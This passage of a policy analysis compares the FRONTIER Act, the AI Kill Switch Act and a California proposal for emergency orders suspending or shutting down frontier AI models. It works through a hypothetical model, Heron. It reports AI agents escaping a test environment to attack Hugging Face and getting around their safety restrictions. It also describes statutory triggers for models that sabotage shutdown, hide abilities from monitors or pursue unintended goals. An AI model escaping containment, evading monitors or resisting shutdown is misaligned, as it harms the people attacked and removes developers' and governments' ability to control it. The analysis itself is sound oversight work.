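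Disclosure is the easiest of Conner's safeguards to adopt. Commerce could have published a one-page notice on 12 June giving the legal authority, the models covered and an expiry date, and sent the details of the jailbreak to Anthropic alone. Cloud companies, customers and other developers would then have known which models were restricted and for how long, and a court would have had specific terms to review.

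Court review would require Congress to say that companies may sue, lift the exemption in section 4821 for orders against AI models, and set a deadline for the first ruling. Judging by the supply-chain case, a first ruling without a deadline would take about a month, longer than the whole June restriction lasted.

The override is the weakest part. Since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress has been unable to cancel an executive action by a simple vote of one or both chambers. It has to pass a new law, which the president can veto, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds majority in each chamber. In 2019 both chambers voted to end President Trump's emergency declaration at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override the veto. A president would probably also veto a resolution to end an order against an AI model. Making every order expire after, say, 30 days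 unless a court or Congress extended it would be more effective, because the government would have to win support for continuing the restriction.

Conner says these safeguards should apply "regardless of the authority used", which may be the most important phrase in his proposal. If Congress created an emergency procedure for AI but left the older laws unchanged, an official could avoid the new deadlines by sending another export-control letter. The FRONTIER Act, a pending bill, addresses this with an exclusivity clause. Such a clause has to be narrow, because the government still needs ordinary export controls to stop a developer from selling model weights to a hostile army. It could leave those controls in place but require the new procedure whenever an order would, in practice, take a model away from users in the United States.

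## The FRONTIER Act: temporary orders by the Commerce Secretary

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would let the Commerce Secretary stop a frontier model, but only for fixed periods and with a hearing. By contrast, when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, it announced no end date and apparently relied on a law that keeps most disputes out of court. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill in the House on 23 July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) traces it to a 269-page discussion draft on AI policy that the two had released in June.

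The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would license the outside bodies that examine developers, which it calls independent verification organizations (IVOs), but not models. Large developers would have to register, but the bill gives no official the power to refuse them.

### Ordinary duties and daily fines

A developer's duties depend on its size:

| Tier | Test | Main duties |
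|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish and follow a safety framework, hire a yearly compliance auditor, and register |
| Very large | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also hire an IVO to judge whether its safety measures are adequate |

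Larkspur, with revenue of about $1.1 billion a year, would be in the middle tier if it has spent $1 billion on AI development.

Some of these duties are stricter than California's. "Loss of control" of a model counts as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, so Larkspur would probably have to report an escape in which Heron stole a customer's files. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and those requirements could stop Larkspur from cutting its outside testing from the promised 60 days to ten.

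A developer that breaks these rules faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. If Larkspur published its audit 30 days late, the maximum would be $30 million. The bill does not specify whether ignoring 12 commitments in a framework is one violation, with a maximum fine of $1 million a day, or 12 violations, with a maximum of $12 million a day. The lower maximum is a third of what Heron earns in a day. The fine for failing to register is only $10,000 a day, which Heron earns in about five minutes.

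The U.S. Attorney General has to sue to collect the fine, so the bill avoids the problem the SEC ran into in *Jarkesy*. A state attorney general who has signed up to receive developers' incident reports can sue too. But if the federal government then sues over the same violations, the state's case stops, and it resumes only if a court dismisses the federal case without a binding decision on the merits. An administration friendly to Larkspur could file its own case, settle it cheaply and probably end the state's case.

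An IVO reports on a very large developer at least every six months and recommends corrections. The developer has 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO then gives its opinion of that response. The bill sets no fine for a developer that rejects the recommendations. Unless the Under Secretary's regulations add a penalty, a developer whose safety measures are inadequate but who poses no imminent danger faces little beyond bad publicity.

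### When a danger counts as imminent

Section 8 lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power over internal use would cover systems like the ones OpenAI itself was running when they attacked Hugging Face.

A catastrophic risk has to be foreseeable and material, and the bill uses the familiar threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve one of three things:

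- help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that isn't publicly available;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape from the control of the developer or a user.

Heron's break-in at a simulated water utility could fit the second, if the Secretary could show that a real attack might seriously injure more than 50 people.

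The word "imminent" restricts the Secretary less than it seems to, because it applies to the risk rather than the harm. The U.S. House of Representatives bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A model that might help someone build a weapon in three years arguably presents a risk today. A judge could reject that reading, and Congress could prevent the dispute by adopting the banking test of whether harm is likely before the ordinary procedure ends.

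### The provisional order

Suppose that Larkspur's other products have grown enough to put it in the top tier, while Heron still earns $3 million a day. Larkspur's IVO concludes that Heron could attack real water utilities without human help. The IVO must refer the matter to the Secretary as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. An IVO that kept quiet to protect its client could lose its licence.

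The Secretary must consider the referral but doesn't have to act on it. Nobody has a duty to make a referral about developers below the top tier. The Secretary can issue an order against any frontier developer, but for the smaller ones he would depend on incident reports, the press or his own staff to alert him.

The Secretary can start with a provisional order, which needs only a "preliminary determination" that the danger exists. He must first notify Larkspur and give it a chance to respond and to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent. In that case he must explain why in writing, serve the explanation with the order, and give Larkspur the chance to fix the problem promptly afterwards. The bill sets no minimum notice period, so a Secretary could give Larkspur an hour's notice and claim to have complied.

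The order must describe the danger and the restrictions, give a timetable for compliance and state the conditions for lifting it. If Larkspur could remove the danger by taking a particular step, the order must describe that step. The Secretary can limit the restrictions to certain users, purposes or channels, so he could cut off Heron's network tools and leave the rest running.

Larkspur could not escape the order by renaming Heron. The order ordinarily also covers modified versions of Heron and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. It also binds anyone who knows about it and helps Larkspur break it, such as a cloud company that keeps Heron running.

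### Heron's calendar

In this example the Secretary acts without notice, and each side uses nearly all the time it has.

| Date | Event | Heron's lost sales |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The IVO concludes that Heron poses an imminent catastrophic risk | None |
| 4 March | Last day for the IVO to tell the Secretary | None |
| 5 March | The Secretary serves a provisional order and Heron goes offline | None |
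| 8 March | Last day for the Secretary to send Congress a copy | $9 million |
| 15 March | Last day for Larkspur to request an expedited hearing, which it does | $30 million |
| 14 April | Last day for the Secretary to hold the hearing and decide | $120 million |
| 16 April | The Secretary issues a final order and Larkspur sues | $126 million |
| 26 April | Last day for the court to set a schedule | $156 million |
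| 15 July | The final order expires unless the Secretary renews it | $396 million |
| 13 October | The first renewal expires unless he renews it again | $666 million |

A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, in this case until 19 April. To replace it with a final order, the Secretary must make a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, with facts and reasons. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that point.

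The hearing deadline is effective because the Secretary loses his power if he misses it. He cannot issue a final order until he has decided Larkspur's case, and the provisional order must still be in force when he does. If he hadn't decided by 19 April, Heron could go back online, and the Secretary could issue another provisional order only on materially different facts. Missing the review deadline in S. 5616 had no such consequence.

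Larkspur could get an answer sooner by asking the Secretary, who has only 14 days to reply, to rescind the order. He must lift any part of the order whose conditions Larkspur has met, or that is no longer needed to prevent an imminent catastrophic risk. If Larkspur disabled Heron's network tools and applied on 6 March, it would hear by 20 March. But it should have the fix ready before it applies, since the Secretary can summarily reject a second application based on nothing new.

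### The Secretary reviews his own order

At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the provisional order and give Larkspur all the information he relied on. This puts Larkspur in a better position than it would have in court, where the challenger normally carries the burden of proof.

However, the Secretary also decides the case. He may appoint a hearing officer, but the bill doesn't require that officer to be independent of him. In the aviation procedure, a separate agency reviews the emergency finding. Here, to overturn the order, the Secretary who took Heron offline would have to admit that he was wrong, perhaps only a month after telling Congress that it could kill people.

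The U.S. House of Representatives text also gives the Secretary a reason not to publish his test methods. Before he makes the finding for a final order, he must prepare a technical assessment of Heron using any relevant methods he has published, but if he has published none, he doesn't need an assessment. Developers need a rule that encourages him to publish, because they can't prepare for tests without seeing the methods.

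### Forty-two days without a court

A court generally can't review a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one. In the example, Larkspur waits 42 days and loses $126 million before it can bring an ordinary lawsuit. If the Secretary never issues a final order, Larkspur may never be able to bring that lawsuit. A Secretary could take Heron offline on weak evidence, let the order expire after 45 days and never have to defend it before a judge. Anthropic's June restriction lasted only 18 days, so a similar order under this bill could also end without review.

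An exception covers claims that section 8, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the act, violates the Constitution. It may not cover a claim that a particular order was unconstitutional, for instance because the Secretary issued it to punish Larkspur for criticising him. Anthropic won in California on that kind of claim. A judge might still hear Larkspur's claim under *Webster v. Doe*, but the company shouldn't have to depend on that.

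Instead of excluding every court for six weeks, Congress could allow a narrow early challenge, limited to whether the Secretary had credible evidence of an imminent danger. The drafters presumably wanted to prevent a judge from putting a dangerous model back online before anyone had properly examined the evidence. That is a reasonable objection to a full trial in the first week, but it doesn't justify barring all early review.

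After a final order, Larkspur can sue only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. That court must set a schedule within ten days of the filing and expedite the case "to the greatest possible extent". The losing side then has 30 days to appeal to the D.C. Circuit. "Expedited" means 30 days at the hearing stage, but neither court has a deadline to rule. The D.C. Circuit also expedited Anthropic's supply-chain case, which took more than six months. At that pace, Larkspur would get its first ruling in mid-October, after the first renewal had expired.

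Filing a lawsuit doesn't suspend the order. The court applies the usual "arbitrary, capricious" standard, which the bill extends to temporary relief. A judge can stay a final order only if she "determines" that it is unlawful, instead of weighing the four factors from *Nken*. Larkspur wouldn't have to prove irreparable injury, but the judge would more or less have to decide the case before granting a stay.

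### Classified evidence

The U.S. House of Representatives bill has no rule for classified evidence at the hearing or in court. It mentions classified material only where it allows notices to Congress to include a classified annex.

Suppose the National Security Agency intercepts messages in which foreign hackers discuss using Heron against a water system. The Secretary must give Larkspur "all information" on which he relied. Read literally, this would force him either to show the company the messages or not to rely on them. The government would almost certainly resist showing them, since people need a security clearance to see such material.

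In court, government lawyers would probably ask the judge to read the messages privately. The law on foreign terrorist organisations expressly allows the government to show classified evidence to the judge alone. Congress could copy that rule, but then Larkspur would have to answer evidence it had never seen. It would be fairer to let lawyers with security clearances see the evidence on Larkspur's behalf, and to require the government to give the company an unclassified summary.

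### What happens to a developer that disobeys

Violating an emergency order carries a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, and again each day counts separately. That maximum is more than three times what Heron earns but only about 8% of Anthropic's daily revenue at its May 2026 rate, so the other sanctions matter more for the largest developers. If the Attorney General shows that a developer has broken an order or is about to, the court must order it to comply, without requiring the usual proof of irreparable harm. Anyone who wilfully violates an order, or directs someone else to, faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

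A developer can challenge the validity of a final order only in a lawsuit it brings itself, not as a defense when it is sued for disobeying the order. The Supreme Court accepted a similar arrangement for wartime price controls in *Yakus v. United States* (1944), because the defendants had had another way to challenge the controls in court.

A provisional order offers no such route. The nearest precedent is probably *Touby v. United States* (1991), which concerned a law that let the Attorney General temporarily ban a new drug without judicial review of the ban. The Court upheld the law, but read it to let a person facing prosecution challenge the ban as a defence. A judge could read section 8 the same way. That might keep the criminal penalty from being struck down, but Larkspur's executives would have to risk prison to get a ruling on the order.

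### Expiry dates as a limit on emergency power

An expiry date means the Secretary has to justify keeping Heron offline, and the order ends if he does nothing. Without one, Larkspur would have to persuade somebody to lift the order. An expiry date also helps against an official who quietly leaves an order in place because lifting it would be embarrassing.

An expiry date may not end an order, because officials can renew their own orders out of habit. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a presidential emergency ends after a year unless the president continues it. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and it was still in force more than 45 years later because every president had renewed it.

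The FRONTIER Act does better, because a renewal needs fresh written findings that Larkspur can challenge in court. The Secretary must also publish final orders and renewals, but can redact sensitive details. He doesn't have to publish provisional orders, so customers might learn of one only when Heron stopped working. The Act doesn't limit the number of renewals or provide a new hearing for each one. Congress could require a judge's approval for any renewal after the first. Heron would have been offline for about seven months by then, so urgency would no longer be a reason to bypass a court.

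Expiry dates can also end an order too soon. If the Secretary's staff finished their findings a day late, a dangerous model would return to the market, and he couldn't issue another provisional order on the same facts. A short extension that only a judge could grant would reduce this risk without giving the Secretary more power.

### The only federal route

Subsection (l) makes section 8 the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the President, may limit a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The subsection covers actions that have the effect of limiting a model as well as those meant to do so. No other law authorises such an action unless it expressly refers to section 8.

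This would close much of the gap that the June restriction exposed. If Commerce used an export-control letter to take Heron offline because hackers might cause a catastrophe, the letter would be unenforceable. Larkspur could sue immediately in the Washington district court. The FRONTIER Act itself creates that right to sue, so the export law's exemption from ordinary review should not block the case. Larkspur would reach a judge sooner than if the Secretary had issued a provisional order.

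But the clause depends on the official's reason. Commerce could maintain that it sent the letter to keep technology away from foreign rivals, or because of a danger too small to count as catastrophic. An official who claims that a model might kill 20 people, rather than 60, does not have to follow section 8 and can look for an older law with weaker review. It helps that the clause applies when catastrophic risk is a "substantial part" of the reason, but Larkspur would have to prove what officials were thinking, possibly about an order that gave no reasons. The clause would not cover the Pentagon's supply-chain designation, because that rested on distrust of Anthropic as a supplier.

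The clause could also hinder the response to an attack. If Heron escaped and began breaking into hospitals, the FBI might want to seize the servers it was running on. The FBI could probably rely on its power to investigate crime, but a seizure to prevent mass deaths would limit Larkspur's use of Heron on the ground that subsection (l) reserves for the Commerce Secretary. The bill doesn't explain how the agencies should work together. An exception would deal with this if it allowed short defensive actions during an attack, followed by a section 8 order within a day or two.

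### What the bill does to state laws

Section 9 would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits or incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as examples of laws the clause is meant to block. California might argue that SB 53 isn't "new" because it has been in force since January 2026. If Congress means to displace those laws, it should name them in the act rather than leave the question to a court.

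Timing is also a problem. Section 9 has no starting date of its own, so it would presumably take effect as soon as the bill became law, but large developers would have a year to publish their federal safety frameworks. For part of that year, California might be unable to enforce its framework rules even though the federal ones had not yet begun.

The list does not mention emergency orders, so states could apparently still create their own powers to stop a model.

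### Supporters and critics

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation calls the bill the most promising proposal so far for governing frontier AI. He likes it because it leaves technical standards to specialists, who can change them as models change, and reserves intervention by Commerce for imminent catastrophes. He also expects IVOs to compete on quality, since no developer wants a slow or incompetent one. That seems too hopeful, because a developer chooses its own IVO and may prefer a lenient one, and an IVO that refers its client to the Secretary may lose that client. The threat of losing their licences discourages IVOs from being lenient, but only if the Under Secretary is willing to revoke them.

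King also finds two gaps in the coverage. A company that has spent well over $10 billion but has no revenue would escape the top tier, because the bill requires both high spending and high revenue. King would require only one. The Under Secretary can raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it, though better methods may produce equally dangerous models with less computing. Both gaps matter for section 8, because a company outside the top tier has no IVO with a duty to warn the Secretary, and the Secretary has no power over a model below the computing threshold.

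Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI had called the June discussion draft "net-negative as written", but he described the FRONTIER Act as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", according to King. When Anthropic later circulated its own draft bill, Bullock thought it "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act (Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*).

Preemption has drawn the most opposition. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the broader version in the June draft, King reports. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, wrote to Senate leaders about federal AI legislation in general. They asked for binding standards set by the government rather than companies, and for a federal minimum that states could exceed. The FRONTIER Act partly meets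 the first request, since the Under Secretary sets minimum requirements for the frameworks that companies write. As introduced, it does not meet the second request.

### Trahan's revision and two other proposals

Obernolte told an industry conference in September that he hoped for a committee hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December, Saxena reports. By 1 December Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without him, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise. Her version would preempt only state laws that are less stringent than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. None of the reported changes deals with section 8, so its 42-day period without court involvement may survive the revision.

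Democrats will hold majorities in both chambers from January, so Trahan may need her co-author less than she did in July. The bill limits what a president can do, and she would still need President Trump to sign it or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November. In the announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs promises civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". "Immediate" suggests a stricter test than "present or impending", though that depends on how the bill defines it. States could adopt stronger protections under the bill. The announcement includes no time limits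 for emergency orders and no way to challenge them in court, and Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

Senate Majority Leader John Thune, a Republican, and Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted their own bill on catastrophic AI risks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) probably describes the same draft, which would override state AI laws, let the government block unsafe models and impose a duty of care on AI companies, meaning a general obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. If the power to block depended on a breach of that duty, then to block Heron, the government would have to show that Larkspur had been careless, whereas section 8 requires only that Heron be dangerous.

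## Shutdown orders in the AI Kill Switch Act and California's proposal

An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would achieve little if the developer had no reliable way to turn its model off. Two other proposals, one in Congress and one in California, would require developers to maintain a way to shut down their models and would let officials order them to use it.

### The federal bill

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026, the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The text Lieu posted is dated 13 July, so details may have changed before introduction. That text puts the Secretary of Homeland Security in charge, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect power grids, hospitals and other essential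 systems from attack.

The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, at the market price of cloud computing. A company is covered if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Larkspur qualifies because Heron brings in about $1.1 billion a year, but a start-up that has just launched its first large model would not. As computing gets cheaper, models as capable as Heron could fall below the $100 million threshold, although CISA has to update the definitions every year.

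CISA's rules would require Larkspur to be able to stop Heron from running, cut off all its users, or suspend a single account or pattern of use. Larkspur would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. In writing the rules, CISA must also consider milder measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version. The rules are due within 90 days of the bill becoming law, but CISA's voluntary standards on how to shut a model down aren't due until 90 days after that.

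### An order needs an incident first

The Secretary can issue an emergency order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". He must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but he doesn't need their agreement. Four kinds of incident count:

- the model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- the model does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
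- the model hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

None of them counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.

*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), a news account on the website of the bill's sponsor, Rep. Ted Lieu, describes a power over systems that "could cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower. If an outside tester reported that Heron had broken into a simulated water utility, the Secretary could do nothing, because the break-in happened in a test. He would have to wait for Heron to do something outside the laboratory, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let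 the Commerce Secretary act on the risk.

The trigger is very broad in another respect, because a loss of control need not hurt anyone. One of the bill's examples is a model disobeying an instruction "in a context relating to critical infrastructure or another high-stakes context". If a hospital told Heron never to move urgent appointments, and Heron moved one to fill a gap in the schedule, the Secretary could call that a covered incident. His response has to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which should rule out a complete shutdown. But large models disobey instructions often enough that he could probably find grounds for some order against any large developer.

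### How long an order lasts and who reviews it

An order under the AI Kill Switch Act has no expiry date, and the Secretary has no express duty to lift it. Larkspur has 48 hours to ask him to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. He then has five days to decide. If he doesn't answer, the request fails, whereas under the FRONTIER Act a missed hearing deadline lets the order lapse. But the automatic refusal also keeps him from delaying a lawsuit by not answering.

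Larkspur can petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. It can probably do so on the first day, because the bill says only that the company "may" ask for reconsideration. But the D.C. Circuit normally dismisses a petition as premature if the same company's request for reconsideration is still pending. If Larkspur made its request at the end of the 48 hours and the Secretary took all five days, Larkspur would wait seven days and lose $21 million in sales before it could sue. The wait in the FRONTIER Act example is 42 days.

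General administrative law provides the remaining rules. Section 705 of the Administrative Procedure Act lets the court suspend the order if Larkspur satisfies the four *Nken* factors, though the federal appeal rules normally require a company to ask the agency for a stay first. Section 706 sets the standard of review, which is the deferential "arbitrary, capricious" test. An appeals court doesn't hear witnesses, so Larkspur should send the Secretary its test logs and expert statements within the 48 hours, or the judges may never consider them.

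Neither the bill nor the general law sets a deadline for the court. In Anthropic's supply-chain case, the D.C. Circuit took 28 days to deny a stay. At that pace, Heron would lose $84 million in sales before the court even decided whether to suspend the order.

The bill may also have a constitutional weakness, because it doesn't guarantee a hearing before or after a shutdown. In *Barry v. Barchi*, the Supreme Court required a prompt hearing after the state suspended a horse trainer's licence. A five-day reconsideration might satisfy that requirement if the Secretary met Larkspur's experts and gave reasons, but not if he let the five days pass without acting.

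The missing expiry date matters most if Larkspur repairs Heron on the tenth day, when it is too late to use the reconsideration procedure. Larkspur can still write to the Secretary, but the bill sets no deadline for his reply and no test for when an order should end. Larkspur could argue in court that a shutdown stops being proportionate once the danger has gone. Congress should add that rule and an expiry date to the bill.

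### Fines for having no off switch

A company that violates the Act faces a fine of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million if it violates the emergency provisions. A daily fine of $2 million should be enough to make Larkspur build a shutdown system, because not building one would save it only the engineering cost. A daily fine of $20 million is nearly seven times Heron's daily revenue and about 16% of Anthropic's at its May 2026 rate.

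The Secretary imposes these fines himself after a hearing, so anyone fined could raise the jury-trial objection that succeeded in *Jarkesy*. The government has a reasonable answer, because disobeying a shutdown order has no close common-law counterpart. But the bill already lets the Attorney General sue for "appropriate relief", and letting him seek the fines in the same lawsuit would avoid the dispute.

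The clause on minor faults has a worse problem. Under the U.S. House text, a violation caused by a "technical defect" doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Suppose the Secretary orders Larkspur to shut Heron down, and the shutdown system fails because of a software fault. Read literally, the clause gives Larkspur 30 days to fix the fault and avoid fines that could otherwise have reached $600 million over that period. The clause makes sense for a badly formatted report, and the drafters should limit it to faults of that kind.

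### The Hugging Face breach as a test of the trigger

Lieu cited the July attack on Hugging Face as a reason to pass the bill, but the bill might not have applied to it. The posted text is dated 13 July, before the attack became public, so the drafters probably weren't thinking of anything like it.

PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* reports that the attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI could argue that the bill doesn't cover a model with no customers and no revenue, but this argument is fairly weak because the shutdown duty applies to "a covered technology of such covered entity". Once a company qualifies through one model, it should also have to be able to shut down its other large models.

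The exception for testing is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI said the attack happened during an internal evaluation that prompts models to attempt advanced cyberattacks, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). OpenAI could therefore argue that everything the agents did was part of a structured test. The government would answer that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in "a controlled environment", which the agents had left. But the bill also exempts "other structured testing", which it doesn't define and which might not require a controlled environment.

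Even without the exception, the government would have to show that the attack was a covered incident. There were no deaths, and OpenAI could say that the agents were pursuing the hacking goal it had given them, but against the wrong target. The government's best reply is that the agents got around the restrictions meant to keep them inside the test, because one of the bill's examples of losing control is a model that alters "safety restrictions" without permission.

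The government has the better case overall, since the point of exempting testing is to let developers provoke dangerous behaviour where it can't hurt anyone. But the Secretary shouldn't have to win this argument during an emergency. Congress could write the exception to end as soon as a model acts on a computer whose owner hasn't agreed to take part in the test.

A better trigger would not have stopped the attack. OpenAI allegedly learned of it only from the victim, and the bill would then have given it 15 days to tell the government. An order could have prevented a repeat by keeping the models offline until OpenAI had secured its test environment. To stop an attack under way, a developer needs monitoring that detects it and cuts the agents off automatically.

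### California's report

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. He returned to the idea after the summer's attacks, asking state agencies on 18 September 2026 how California could require a "kill switch", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives as one reason that AI agents had worked, "at times independently and at times collectively", to defeat companies' security protocols.

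The Government Operations Agency published its answer, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 16 November. It had consulted the state's Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an account by the Anadolu news agency, describes how an order would work:

1. State officials need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat, or of a serious risk that people will lose control of the model.
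2. They choose the least restrictive measure that is enough to remove the threat.
3. The order takes effect at once and stays in force while a court reviews it.
4. The developer can challenge the order and ask the court for a temporary injunction.
5. Officials rescind the order once the imminent danger has passed.
6. The Office of Emergency Services investigates after every order, identifies lessons and updates the state's safety guidance.

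The developer is responsible for dealing with the danger first. According to Saxena in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, the state would step in only if the developer "cannot or will not contain it". If Larkspur promptly cut off Heron's network tools after the tester's report, the state would have no reason to issue an order. If Larkspur refused, officials could order it to cut off the tools while the hospital went on booking appointments.

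The condition is harder to apply when a developer denies the danger. Commerce restricted Fable 5 in June after reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* cites a White House official who told Politico that the government had acted only after "begging them for hours to work with us". Anthropic argued that other models could do the same things, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders supported that defence in an open letter. An official could see the defence as a refusal to act. California would still need compelling evidence of the danger, which would have been hard to find if the same abilities were already widely available.

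"Compelling" seems stricter than the "adequate evidence" that the FRONTIER Act requires at its hearing. One tester's report on Heron might be adequate but not compelling until a second laboratory confirmed it. A strict standard protects developers from false alarms, but it leaves a dangerous model running while the state waits for confirmation. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring stronger evidence for more severe restrictions. A single credible report might be enough to block Heron's network tools for a week, while a complete shutdown would need a confirmed result.

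According to the report, the evidence would come from licensed independent verification organizations, which would test the largest developers' models continuously and give the state their unredacted findings. California might also assign these organizations to developers instead of letting developers hire them. Rif Saurous of the testing nonprofit METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, CalMatters reports.

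Developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical incident, and the state would widen the definition of an incident. The wider definition would help most with an escape like the one in July, which SB 53's definition may not cover.

### Writing the safeguards into law

The promised injunction needs careful drafting, because California's Code of Civil Procedure generally forbids injunctions that stop officials from carrying out a statute for the public benefit. Courts make exceptions when the statute is unconstitutional or the officials have exceeded their powers. Larkspur might complain only that officials misjudged the evidence, so a new law should say clearly that a court can suspend a shutdown order on that ground. Review could then be very quick, because California judges can hear an urgent request for a temporary restraining order, a short-term injunction, on about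 a day's notice.

A duty to rescind is also weak if only the officials who issued the order decide when the danger has passed. Larkspur should be able to apply for rescission and get an answer within a fixed number of days, as it could under the FRONTIER Act.

The investigation after each order is a good idea that the federal bills lack. H.R. 9917 requires an audit, but only to check that the developer obeyed. California's investigation could also show that an order was a mistake, which would help the state set a better threshold. But the Office of Emergency Services belongs to the governor's administration and helped with the report. If it also advised on the order, it would be judging its own work. An outside investigator would be more likely to say that the state had shut down a safe model.

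### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

California's recommendations have no legal force, and the state cannot yet order this kind of shutdown. On 23 November, Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he left office. He predicted that the next administration would finish the work, but "five, six months later" (KALW, *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office*, 2026).

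The calendar made his timetable unrealistic. The old legislature's session ended on 30 November, and all its pending bills lapsed. Chris Micheli, an expert on the legislature, explained in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session* (2026) that the new legislature would meet for about two hours on 7 December to organise itself and then break until 4 January. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, takes office that day.

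On 1 December Newsom said four lawmakers, whom he didn't name, had drafted bills based on the report. He planned an executive order for the following week so that agencies could start preparing for laws not yet passed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). Such an order can save time on hiring and planning, but the legislature would still have to create the shutdown power. Becerra, who would probably call any special session, has promised "real shutdown authority".

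H.R. 9917 will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first. PolicyRisk lists Moran and Anna Paulina Luna as Republican cosponsors as of early October, but most of the others are Democrats. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that kill switches might win very large majorities in the next Congress, though he is less sure of this than of support for tighter export controls on China. If President Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. By Wiblin's count, Democrats will have at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats, so even if they all voted to override, they would need up to 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

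### What a shutdown order can reach

How much an order achieves depends mostly on who controls the computers that run the model.

| Where the model is | What an order to its developer can achieve |
|---|---|
| On computers the developer owns or rents, serving customers | Stop it for everyone or for selected users |
| In training or internal use | Stop it, if the government knows about it |
| Published for anyone to download | Stop the developer's own service and further downloads from its site, but not existing copies |
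| Stolen, or copied elsewhere by the model itself | Very little until someone finds the computers |

An order against a hosted model can be only as narrow as the developer's controls allow, as Anthropic's worldwide shutdown in June showed. If a developer can't suspend particular accounts and uses, the "least restrictive" option could still be switching off the whole model. H.R. 9917 requires developers to have these controls, which is valuable even if the Secretary never orders a full shutdown.

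Stopping a model doesn't undo what it has already done. An AI agent needs its model at every step, so Larkspur could halt all of Heron's agents by shutting Heron down. But if an agent had installed an ordinary program on a water utility's network, that program would keep running until the utility found and removed it.

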